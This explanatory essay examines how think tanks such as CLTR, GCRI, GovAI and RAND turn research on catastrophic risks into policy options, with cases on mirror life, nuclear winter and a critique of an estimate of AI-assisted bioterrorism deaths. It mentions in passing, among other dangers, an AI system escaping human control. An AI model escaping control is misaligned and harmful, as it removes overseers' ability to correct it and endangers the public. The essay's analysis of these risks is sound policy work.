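# How Think Tanks Carry Research on Catastrophic Risk into Government Decisions

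## What is a catastrophic-risk think tank, and what does it translate?

A catastrophic-risk think tank is an organisation outside government that studies events which could kill a large part of humanity or cripple civilisation. Its subjects usually include nuclear war, pandemics and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It tries to turn research on these events, much of which comes from universities, into measures that governments and companies can adopt.

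Mirror life is a recent case. The building blocks of living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed. Known life consistently uses left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but in 2024 a group of scientists published a 300-page technical report on what might happen if somebody did. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. In broad terms, the scientists advised against building one.

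An official can believe all of this and still not know what to do. A ban on everything "mirror" would also stop chemists from studying single mirror molecules as possible medicines. It is also not obvious whether a research funder, a safety regulator, a parliament or a treaty conference should act.

British officials put the problem to experts at a roundtable on 22 January 2025, chaired by Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. They asked about the risks and opportunities along the pathway from cell components to self-replicating cells. According to the meeting note from the Government Office for Science (2025), the experts wanted a clear distinction between mirror components, meaning individual molecules such as peptides and enzymes, and anything that can copy itself. That distinction is more useful to a regulator than the original warning, though the note is advice and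 not government policy.

Two think tanks have since gone further. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London, separates the open scientific questions that researchers can safely answer to help a country prepare from those whose answers would remove a technical barrier to building the organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, a large American research organisation, urges policymakers to start early on the slow measures: legislation, treaties and international engagement. These are still proposals. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, CLTR's Paul-Enguerrand Fady regretted that the major scientific bodies had not put one in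 place.

### The terms

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or destroy human civilisation worldwide. The term came into wider use with a 2008 book co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and organisations define it slightly differently. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, refers to events that could "significantly harm or even destroy human civilization". RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), which announces an assessment of six threats and hazards, uses a slightly broader definition that includes events that could set civilisation back. British bodies often say "extreme risk", which CLTR's *About* page defines as a high-impact threat with global reach, citing Covid-19 as a demonstration of the impact. Existential risk is a narrower term, which the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of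 Existential Risk* page defines as a risk that threatens "the existence of our entire species".

These differences in definition matter when someone claims a success. Better preparation for another Covid clearly reduces extreme risk in CLTR's sense, but it is harder to say whether it does much to reduce the risk of civilisation ending.

"Think tank" is harder to define. In Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, James McGann, a political scientist who spent years classifying these organisations, reviewed the attempts at a definition and found that scholars had not agreed on one. His own definition covers permanent institutions that produce policy-oriented research, analysis and advice to help policymakers and the public make informed decisions. The main dispute is over independence. American writers tend to include it in the definition, but German and Dutch think tanks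 often have close ties to political parties, and some countries require a ministry's sponsorship. Even RAND, which everyone counts as a think tank, has depended on government contracts for almost all its revenue. McGann therefore includes affiliated bodies, such as the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the US Congress.

That is too wide for a study of how outsiders influence governments. In the narrower sense, a think tank is an organisation outside government that produces research and advice meant to inform public policy. McGann points out in the same Brookings chapter that an institution can be autonomous without being objective or nonpartisan. GCRI and CLTR both call themselves "nonpartisan", which means only that an organisation is not aligned with or working for a political party. It may still have firm views about what the law should be.

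Translation means turning scholarly findings into policy options that a named decision-maker could adopt. A policy option is a specific action with someone responsible for it, a legal or budgetary route, a cost and an expected effect. The idea of translation comes from medicine, where "bench to bedside" describes the path from laboratory science to everyday care. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) treats translation as a mostly one-way process in which someone repackages technical findings for policymakers. Brokering is a two-way conversation in which a third party, the knowledge broker, connects those who produce research with those who might use it. A broker can be a person or an organisation, and the council names think tanks among the organisations that usually act as brokers.

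Most catastrophic-risk think tanks try to do both. RAND's mirror-life strategy conveys a scientific warning to government. CLTR's list of safe and unsafe questions also works in the other direction, by pointing researchers to work that would help a government prepare. Despite the confident vocabulary, it is uncertain whether any of this makes officials use more research. In 2012 the National Research Council judged the record on translation "far from clear".

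### What officials do with research

"Use" is ambiguous too. The American sociologist Carol Weiss spent much of her career studying what governments do with social science, and scholars cite her distinctions between kinds of use most often.

In instrumental use, the kind most people imagine, research shapes a particular decision. During Covid-19 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the British government convenes in a crisis, met around a hundred times. Modern Civil Service's *Celebrating excellent science advice at the heart of decision making* (2025) credits it with informing the early efforts to limit spread and the introduction of testing, treatment and vaccines. This is a government blog praising the government's own advisers, so the size of the effect is open to argument, but the route from advice to decision was short. Weiss's 1979 paper, as summarised in AcaWiki's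 *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, says that a study only occasionally affects a decision directly, and that the decision is then usually a "low-level narrow-gauge" one.

In conceptual use, which is slower, research changes how officials think about a problem without determining any particular decision. Weiss wrote in 1977, as quoted by Conaway, that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". The distinction between mirror molecules and mirror cells may be an example. It commits no department to anything, but an official who has absorbed it will read the next grant application differently. Weiss called this process enlightenment but did not assume it was benign. Ideas that gradually reach government this way can be oversimplified or wrong, and Weiss coined "endarkenment" for that result.

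Officials also use research symbolically, citing it to support a position they already hold or commissioning it to put off a decision. Weiss grouped strategic and symbolic moves together as "tactical" use, and later scholars made symbolic use a separate category. An early example from catastrophic-risk research began in 1983, when the astronomer Carl Sagan and co-authors warned that a nuclear war could chill the planet, an effect they called nuclear winter. The Pentagon responded in a March 1985 report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). Under "Policy Implications", its table of contents lists deterrence, the existing programme to modernise nuclear weapons, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, the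 Pentagon accepted that a civilisation-ending freeze was possible but saw no need to re-examine nuclear strategy. Sagan told a House hearing that the report would earn a D, or perhaps a C minus, as a student paper, and that the Pentagon had used the research to justify its arms policies instead of reappraising them.

Sagan was a party to the dispute, though, and the US government was spending millions of dollars on nuclear winter research in the same period, more than a purely symbolic interest would require. Real cases tend to be mixed like this. The National Research Council concluded that the types of use overlap, that researchers cannot observe how an official thinks, and that officials themselves probably cannot say exactly how they used a study. It also found some merit in self-serving citation, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find evidence harder to ignore.

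A footnote in a government strategy is ambiguous evidence of a think tank's influence. The cited paper might have determined the decision, changed how the drafters saw the issue, or been cited only to bolster a decision they had already made.

### The organisations

GCRI is the clearest example of a cross-risk institute, which works on nuclear war, pandemics, climate and AI together. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference on risk analysis. The argument for working across risks is that a measure against one danger can make another worse. A 2013 paper by Baum and colleagues, listed on GCRI's *Solutions & Strategy* page, gives an example. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could hold down global temperatures, but if another catastrophe stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would return quickly on top of that catastrophe. Specialists in climate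 or pandemics alone might miss this. But funders and colleagues have mostly preferred targeted work, and by the end of 2024 Baum was the only core team member left. He wrote in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that the institute had considered disbanding but had decided to rebuild.

CLTR directs its work at one government, Britain's, and has its offices in Whitehall among the ministries. It was still active in late 2026. It currently focuses on pandemics, whether natural or AI-engineered, and on dangers from AI itself, such as accidents in critical infrastructure or a gradual handover of important decisions to machines. It counts nuclear weapons and extreme climate change as extreme risks but leaves them to others.

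AI policy institutes cover a narrower subject but serve a wider audience. GovAI, now about ten years old, serves companies as well as governments, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes two lines of work, analysis and training people. One example of the analysis is a 2025 report by Luca Righetti. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a minister cannot judge the size of the risk from a test score alone, so Righetti built a model to convert scores into estimates of harm. If AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached similar medians,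 all with high uncertainty. Even so, a finance ministry can compare the estimate with other figures.

The training may matter as much. GovAI put 74 people through a three-month fellowship in 2025, and that year alumni of its programmes went to the US Senate, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. Its research team grew from 11 to 17, and it planned to expand its presence in Washington in 2026.

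RAND differs mainly in scale, since catastrophic risk is the work of one division in a much larger institution. That division, Global and Emerging Risks, covers subjects from AI and biological threats to climate and great-power competition. In late 2025 RAND merged its technology-policy centre with a biosecurity centre. The merged centre, *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, was publishing on American strategy for superintelligence in September 2026. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in November 1945, and FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) now describes it as a think tank for "mitigating global catastrophic threats".

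GCRI and CLTR make the boldest claims about linking scholarship to power. GCRI says that it "bridges the world of scholarship and the world of professional practice". In describing its strategy, it adds that decision-makers often do not share its values, so it tries to find solutions that "work from their perspective, not ours". CLTR offers government "extra hands", impartial thinking and practical policy steps. Both organisations have an interest in being believed, and only the policy record can show whether officials used their work.

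### What the neighbours can do

Several other kinds of body work on the same risks, and each has a power that think tanks lack.

A university centre can study a question for years without a client, and it can lend its university's standing to a proposal. Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 to steer a little of Cambridge's intellect and reputation towards human survival. CSER still operates, within Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. On its *About us* page, it reports that it has held more than thirty workshops for academics, officials and companies, and that workshops it co-organised at the Vatican fed into the papal encyclical on climate change. McGann would count such a centre as a university-affiliated think tank, but it is useful to distinguish the two by what their staff are expected to achieve. A think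 tank publishes to change policy, so a study that changes nothing is a disappointment there, though it need not be at a university.

Lobbyists can openly promote a client's interests without producing supporting research. Campaign groups can organise mass protests, as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament did in Cold War Britain. Think tanks have few members to mobilise, and American ones that operate as charities may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. The distinction can blur, though, because some think tanks do little original research and mainly put a slant on other people's. McGann observes in the Brookings chapter that these think tanks often have more influence with policymakers than more scholarly ones.

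Official science advisers have access by right. The British government's chief scientific adviser attends COBR, the cabinet's emergency committee, when a crisis calls for scientific advice, and often briefs the prime minister directly. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, David King saw the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Most ministries also have their own adviser, and the *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials* places these advisers at director or director-general level, near the top of the civil service. Think tanks need an invitation to such meetings, but they can speak more freely outside them, as Fady did in calling for a moratorium when the official roundtable had offered only advice.

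An expert panel can have broader backing than any single institute. Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, mandated a regular scientific review of advanced AI. More than a hundred experts contributed to its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, each nominated a member of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback on the report (Bengio, 2026). The writers had full discretion over the content, but the report endorses no particular policy, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also states on its page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Not endorsing policies probably makes it easier for countries as different as China, Kenya and Germany to take part. It also leaves others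 to decide what to do about the findings, and think tanks are among those who offer to help.

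## Why does research on catastrophic risk seldom reach decisions unaided?

Officials who work near these risks mostly doubt that governments have them under control. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people from late 2019 through 2020. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the rest came from civil society groups and companies. All dealt with the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not always with catastrophes. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers asked everyone the same open questions and followed up on some of the answers.

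Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, asked for introductions to others, and tried to balance seniority, type of institution and technology. They reached some very senior people this way, but probably also people who already knew academics in the field and found the subject interesting. Officials in a typical ministry might therefore be less worried about catastrophic risk than the people in this sample.

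The researchers grouped what they heard under four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government. The sceptics doubted whether existing arrangements would work. Two of them spoke about pandemics in the months before Covid-19 arrived. In early 2020 a UN policy lead on health security said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". In late 2019 a senior government adviser feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with homeland security after September 11.

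Nathan and Hyams use "realism" to mean an acute awareness of power and incentives. States guard their mandates and budgets, and international civil servants worry about the news cycle and rival agencies. Yet many interviewees thought that one well-placed person could still change something, a theme Nathan and Hyams call "influence". One interviewee described helping a congressional staffer change a small piece of language in a directive, which led to a significant amount of money for ethics research even though the member of Congress did not really care about the issue. Several interviewees put most of their hope outside government, in codes of conduct, technical standards, investors' decisions and better incentives for scientists to work on safety policy.

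When interviewees discussed influence, they often talked about wording. One explained that if a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury will ask what that means and what the return on it is, and budget officers have no standard definition to work with. One interviewee thought that the vocabulary of catastrophe "scares" senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" would be closer to ideas they already use. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that in a few years they could tell a four-star general about working on existential risk "and not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper".

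The interviewees were also wary of sweeping reforms. The UN health security lead said that because of bureaucratic turf battles and mission creep, "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". Nathan and Hyams call this a Burkean mood, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who distrusted reform from abstract principles, and they found it mostly among people working on specific problems. Scholars, by contrast, have proposed commissioners to speak for future generations. Bostrom has gone much further, arguing that unknown dangers from new technology give a strong reason for world government and unprecedented surveillance. New institutions of this kind did not come up naturally in the interviews. This may be because officials know from experience that such bodies fail, or because they would rather reform other institutions than their own, but the interviews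 don't show which.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim they can. The answers about AI are also dated. One interviewee who wrote AI policy was unsure how anyone would respond to a big international crisis involving AI, but that interview took place before the Bletchley summit and before Britain had an AI Security Institute.

### What the field supplies

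The research is young, and there is not much of it. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document that mentions "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437, grouped those that cite the same references, and discarded the groups unrelated to the subject. Output rose from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

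*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, found only 455 documents up to 2024 for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" in Scopus, a commercial database. The first count may be too high, because "existential risk" also appears in papers about the troubles of a particular industry. But both counts miss a good deal of research. Researchers in this field often publish in think-tank reports or on web forums, and share some work only as Google documents, so an official who searches the journals will not find it.

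Both reviews attribute most publications to the United States and Britain, with Jehn and colleagues putting the share at around 60% and Sundaram and Mani at 64.8%. African authors account for 1.1% in Sundaram and Mani's count, and they found no institution in Asia or Africa that explicitly focuses on these risks. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that wanted advice would have to get it from abroad.

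About a quarter of the field's publications each year concern AI. Surprisingly, nuclear war does not form a group of its own, partly because scholars of nuclear war have had their own literature since 1945 and do not need the newer label, so the search misses much of their work. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Boyd and Wilson, who searched the UN's digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war. Anyone who went from the UN's documents to the research at that time would have found scholars discussing a different danger, though diplomats have surely heard more about AI since then.

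Practical studies can also be hard to find because they often leave out the field's terms, while many of the documents that use those terms discuss broad ideas. A paper from Jehn's own group on how seaweed could help feed people after a nuclear war mentions neither "global catastrophic risk" nor "existential risk". Someone in an agriculture ministry who searched for either term would find philosophical work but miss this study.

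Jehn and colleagues conclude that many countries do not yet take this research into account in their national risk assessments. They are probably right, but they counted papers rather than policies, so they base this conclusion on argument and other people's work. They are also insiders. Several work at CSER or at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies food supply after global catastrophes, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the review.

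### Why these risks fit badly into government

Even if research on catastrophic risk were plentiful, concrete and easy to find, officials would have trouble with it, because a catastrophe that has never happened is unlike most of what they deal with.

Societies can learn to manage a shared resource such as a fishery because they see it decline and can try again. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) describes the opposite case, rare catastrophes that give societies no such chance to learn. People find it hard to worry about something they have never seen, and an enormous death toll moves them less than one person's story. The usual legal penalties also fail to deter anyone. Wiener adds that the public tends to worry more than experts do about familiar, vivid risks but less about rare catastrophes. A politician who waits for voters to raise the subject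 may therefore wait a long time. Wiener also cautions that a measure against one catastrophe can cause another, as in GCRI's example of interrupted spraying in the upper atmosphere. An official may therefore have good reason to ask for more analysis.

The lack of precedents also makes the probabilities hard to defend. Jehn and colleagues report that earlier reviewers found many methods for estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, some clearly better than others, and criticised the field for often relying on the flawed ones. Finance ministries like to multiply a probability by a cost. GovAI's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics lets them do this, but GovAI had to base it on the judgement of a handful of experts and forecasters, and a sceptical official can reasonably ask why those people should know. The grids on which governments plot likelihood against impact can also hide how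 much the risks differ in scale. If the top impact category starts at a few thousand deaths, it includes both a bad flood and the end of civilisation.

Elections are another obstacle. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand, even though a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided damage. If that is right, politicians have a stronger electoral incentive to fund relief than preparedness.

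Newer work casts doubt on this. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2025) reports that Americans strongly support preventing disasters, even in the groups most opposed to it, and even when prevention means higher taxes or less relief. It also examines election results, which suggest that people vote accordingly. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that the 2009 study inferred what voters wanted from how they voted, without asking them. It also describes a 2023 survey in which the median voter, given $100 million to divide, put 48% into preparedness, a far larger share than the United States spends.

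Both findings could be true. Voters may want prevention and still not notice when an incumbent has paid for it, because no disaster follows. Politicians may also have misjudged the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment with American state legislators and members of the public, found the public as interested in preparedness as in relief, and concluded that legislators were failing to use that support.

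In the same experiment, information about past losses could motivate support for preparedness without anyone having to make difficult predictions about the future. New loss figures are available from floods and hurricanes every few years, but nobody has them for an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people or an AI system that escaped control. The encouraging polling on ordinary disasters may therefore not apply to the dangers that researchers in this field care about most.

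Many of the benefits also go to other countries. A country that prevents a pandemic pays for it alone, though everyone benefits. Nathan and Hyams's health security lead pointed out that if Britain and the United States produce something the whole world needs in a crisis, their politicians' first obligation is to their own citizens, whatever agreements they have signed. On regulation, the director of a non-governmental organisation said that if one country puts safeguards on a technology, businesses may move to a country without them.

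It is also often unclear which part of government is responsible for a catastrophic risk. Jehn and colleagues note that governments build most agencies around specific hazards, not around catastrophic risk as a category. An earthquake agency has no reason to read about pandemics. Several bodies could take on mirror life, so each can reasonably assume that another will. Even when a risk has its own agency, funding can be unreliable. A senior epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams that even Public Health England and the American Centers for Disease Control found it very hard to get steady funding from year to year, because treasuries see emergencies as unpredictable exceptions.

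### How much of this is ordinary?

Researchers in almost every field complain that governments ignore them. In 1979 the American social scientist Nathan Caplan argued that academics and policymakers are two poorly connected communities with different rules, languages and rewards, and this became a standard explanation. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* re-examines the theory and notes that it has critics and that scholars still disagree about why academics supply so much more research than officials demand.

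Caplan's picture of two communities fits catastrophic risk in some ways. Nathan and Hyams heard, for instance, that profit and academic tenure give scientists little reason to work on biosafety policy. But there seem to be more than two communities, and some of the worst gaps lie between government departments. The clearest failure of language in the interviews was an argument over "preparedness" between a health ministry and a treasury. Several interviewees had also worked on more than one side, and one with experience of science policy in government and in a large corporation was surprised to find both bureaucratic and divided into silos.

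The broadest evidence on ordinary barriers comes from *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014), which counted how many of 145 studies, mostly about health, mentioned each obstacle. Poor access to research appeared in 63 studies; unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings in 54; bad timing or lack of opportunity in 42; policymakers' weak research skills in 26; and costs in 25. Forty-nine studies mentioned that collaboration helped.

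Politics is mostly absent from the top of this list. Twelve studies discussed political pressures, finances and competing priorities, and three mentioned lobby groups or vested interests. Only 26 studies fell under even a broad heading for other pressures on policy. Taken at face value, this is good news for think tanks, since access, clarity and timing are what they offer to improve.

The count by Oliver and colleagues should not be taken at face value, because it records how many studies mention an obstacle without weighing its importance. An obstacle that appears in three studies could matter more than one that appears in sixty. Most of the studies relied on interviews or surveys, and only 11 observed anyone at work. Academics wrote or co-wrote 137 of the reports, and researchers often outnumbered everyone else in the samples that included them. Researchers who are asked why nobody used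 their work will naturally think of access and timing, while officials have little reason to tell an interviewer that they read the study but sided with a lobby instead. The same barriers also appeared in very different countries and fields, which Oliver and colleagues suspect may reflect similar methods more than similar governments. Nathan and Hyams also relied on interviews, but most of their interviewees were describing their own institutions, and the interviewees talked a good deal about power.

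### What better communication could remove

Nathan and Hyams divide the obstacles into two kinds. The first kind is close to accidental. Nobody opposes the policy, but the subject has no agreed vocabulary, falls between agencies, or loses out to that day's work. One interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". A short, clear paper from someone the official trusts could plausibly help here, although only trials can show whether it does. The second kind comes from economic and military competition between states and from the pressure of elections. Nathan and Hyams's table of obstacles and opportunities lists competition between states as an obstacle, with no corresponding opportunity.

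Elections may be partly an information problem, though, as well as a political one. If legislators underestimate public support for prevention, someone can show them the polling. Voters can be misinformed too. Bechtel and Mannino traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing information or misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of personal experience of disasters (WashU, *Preparation versus relief*, 2021). Some apparent political constraints may therefore be mistaken beliefs, which are much easier to address.

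Competition between states is a different kind of obstacle, because the officials involved may understand the research well. Nathan and Hyams compare it to climate policy, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science without acting decisively on it. The Pentagon responded to research on nuclear winter in much the same way in 1985. A better-written summary would not have changed its strategy. If anything could have, it was probably pressure from voters or an agreement with the Soviet Union.

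Nathan and Hyams suspect that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" puts off officials, who respond better to familiar terms such as "risk assessment", but that it may help make the public aware of these dangers as a class. Jehn and colleagues also see hope in public engagement, because many people in the 1980s had not heard of nuclear winter and were gravely concerned once they had. A think tank could use familiar terms with officials and "global catastrophic risk" in newspapers, but officials who read the newspapers would still see the phrase.

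## How is a research finding turned into a policy option?

A minister who accepts a warning still needs a policy to adopt. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, wrote at the start of 2026 that decision-makers often lack "a full picture of the policy options available to them". To provide that picture, an analyst has to find out who will make the decision and when, gather the evidence, say how uncertain it is, and express the risk in units the decision-maker already uses. Then the analyst compares possible measures and checks who has the legal power and the budget for each. Critics and officials should look for flaws in the draft before it goes out. The order of these steps is loose, because the analyst can have to return to the evidence after a good objection late in the process.

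In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) did an unusual amount of this work in public. The paper estimates that there would be 12,000 additional expected deaths a year if AI gave lone attackers a certain amount of help, and anyone can check most of the arithmetic. But Righetti stopped before the last steps and left the choice of policy to others.

### The decision and its owner

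Righetti's work addresses whether an AI company should add safeguards before it releases a model that does well on tests of dangerous biological skill. The company decides this first, and a government may later decide whether to compel it. Righetti uses one measure from each, OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" and the grid of likelihood and impact in Britain's National Risk Register. A think tank working on its own initiative has to guess in this way who will make the decision. For RAND's 2024 assessment of six threats, the decision-maker was known from the start because Congress had required the work by law.

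Righetti also narrowed the question to one danger, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The estimate excludes states, better-resourced groups and other kinds of biological attack. This restriction made the calculation possible, but it also means that a reassuring answer about AI would apply only to this danger.

### From a test result to a death toll

Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

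- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles, including the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of people an epidemic would kill.

The evidence for these is very uneven. Governments publish good counts of graduates, and scholars have data on epidemics going back to 1600. Hardly anyone knows how many people would want to start an epidemic, and the top of Righetti's range for that rate is a hundred times the bottom. To estimate how long an attacker would persevere, Righetti combined case studies of terrorist plots with a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. *Forecasting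 LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey. As a check, Righetti looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

In the AI scenario, a randomised trial shows the ten-point rise in graduates' laboratory success, and AI also helps with planning. The number of people capable of making a virus then rises about elevenfold in the model, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

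Besides the trial result, Righetti's scenario assumes that AI doubles the success rate of people with biology doctorates, and that people without one become twice as likely to attempt an attack once they expect to succeed. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year, compared with 14,000 in the full scenario. Officials should know that the higher figure depends on these added assumptions, because no laboratory trial can measure whether AI makes people more willing to attack.

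The headline figures are simple to take apart. The yearly chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is 0.85 percentage points, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. So:

12,000 deaths ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

$100 billion ÷ 12,000 deaths ≈ $8.3 million per death

The second figure is close to the $8.75 million that Righetti used, the US government's inflation-adjusted value for a life saved. The multiplication gives $105 billion, which Righetti rounds.

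The 1.4 million is harder to reconcile with the report, where Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The figures differ because Righetti ran the model 100,000 times, drawing each quantity from its range, and reported the median result. A few runs with enormous death tolls raise the average but barely change the median. In the AI scenario, one run in twenty gives 305,000 or more deaths a year, and those runs alone add at least 15,000 to the average. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, which a finance ministry would also want, so the headline figure of 14,000 is too low on Righetti's own assumptions.

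Nearly all of the $100 billion is the value placed on lives, so the figure depends on the value chosen for each life. Righetti lists other defensible values, including $3 million for a global population, which would reduce the total to $36 billion. Lost economic output, which Righetti leaves out of the headline figure, would add only about $570,000 per death, or $7 billion in total.

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti concludes that the AI scenario meets this definition, but it reaches the threshold for deaths only as a yearly average. In nearly every year nobody would die, and about once a century an epidemic would probably kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. Such an epidemic would count as severe harm whether or not AI had helped to cause it. AI changes the probability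 of an epidemic, but the definition that Righetti quotes does not specify a probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that thresholds for rare, extreme events are hard to set partly because reliable risk estimates are lacking.

### How well the estimate survived its critics

In March and April 2025, Righetti paid six subject experts $1,000 each and five superforecasters $400 each to spend about five hours on the model. They read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, gave their own range for each quantity, and saw the result the model produced from their answers. They could then give a final judgement that differed from that result. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. Righetti picked experts who were easy to reach but tried to include people known to disagree.

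| Median estimate | Yearly chance, now → with AI | Expected deaths a year, now → with AI | Extra deaths | Value at $8.75 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 | 2,000 | $18 billion |

Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar, and they are when compared with the uncertainty, since Righetti's 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000. But a policy analyst cares most about the extra deaths, and the reviewers' medians imply only a sixth as many as Righetti estimates. Subtracting one median from another is crude, and with six people, one changed answer could shift the result considerably. Even so, "about $100 billion" is Righetti's own estimate, not a figure the reviewers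 agreed on.

The reviewers had also seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own, which tends to make answers more alike. The larger survey by Williams and colleagues is a useful check because its respondents had not seen those numbers. On the closest comparable question, their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from about 0.3% to about 2%, roughly twice Righetti's figures. Righetti suspects that part of the gap comes from laboratory accidents, which were included in the survey but not in the model.

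The choice of forecasters can affect a risk estimate more than how carefully they reason. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares domain experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of deaths from genetically engineered pandemics. The experts' forecasts implied an expected yearly death rate of 0.046% of the population, about eleven times the superforecasters' 0.0041%. A think tank that consulted only one group could give a treasury a precise figure without revealing that the other group would have given a very different one.

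Routine checks are useful too. One of Righetti's summary tables labels a row of percentages as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but the totals make sense only if it is the share who get through. The same row shows 33% in one table and 26% in another. These look like labelling and editing errors and may not affect the result, but a sceptical treasury economist would find them within an hour.

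The six experts, none of them a serving official, checked whether the probabilities were reasonable. An official would also ask who has to act, under what power, and what happens if they don't.

### What the number can settle

Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the added risk. That would be worth about $10 billion a year on Righetti's figures and a little under $2 billion on the six experts' figures. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year, it is worth having on either estimate, so the official does not need to settle which is right. If it costs $5 billion, the decision depends on which estimate the official believes, and more research might be worth paying for.

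The number also helps governments judge how strongly to respond. Righetti thinks that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would call for "action, but not overreaction", and that governments should weigh them against other health priorities such as natural pandemics. Righetti compares this to cars, for which governments required seat belts but did not ban driving. Righetti mentions several safeguards that companies could use, including filtering a model's answers, removing dangerous material from its training data, and limiting who can use it.

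An official choosing among these would need to know how much each one reduces the risk, what it costs, how much legitimate research it obstructs, and whether an attacker could switch to a model without it. Righetti's model can help with the first question if someone supplies a safeguard's effect on one of the six quantities, but it cannot show who ought to pay.

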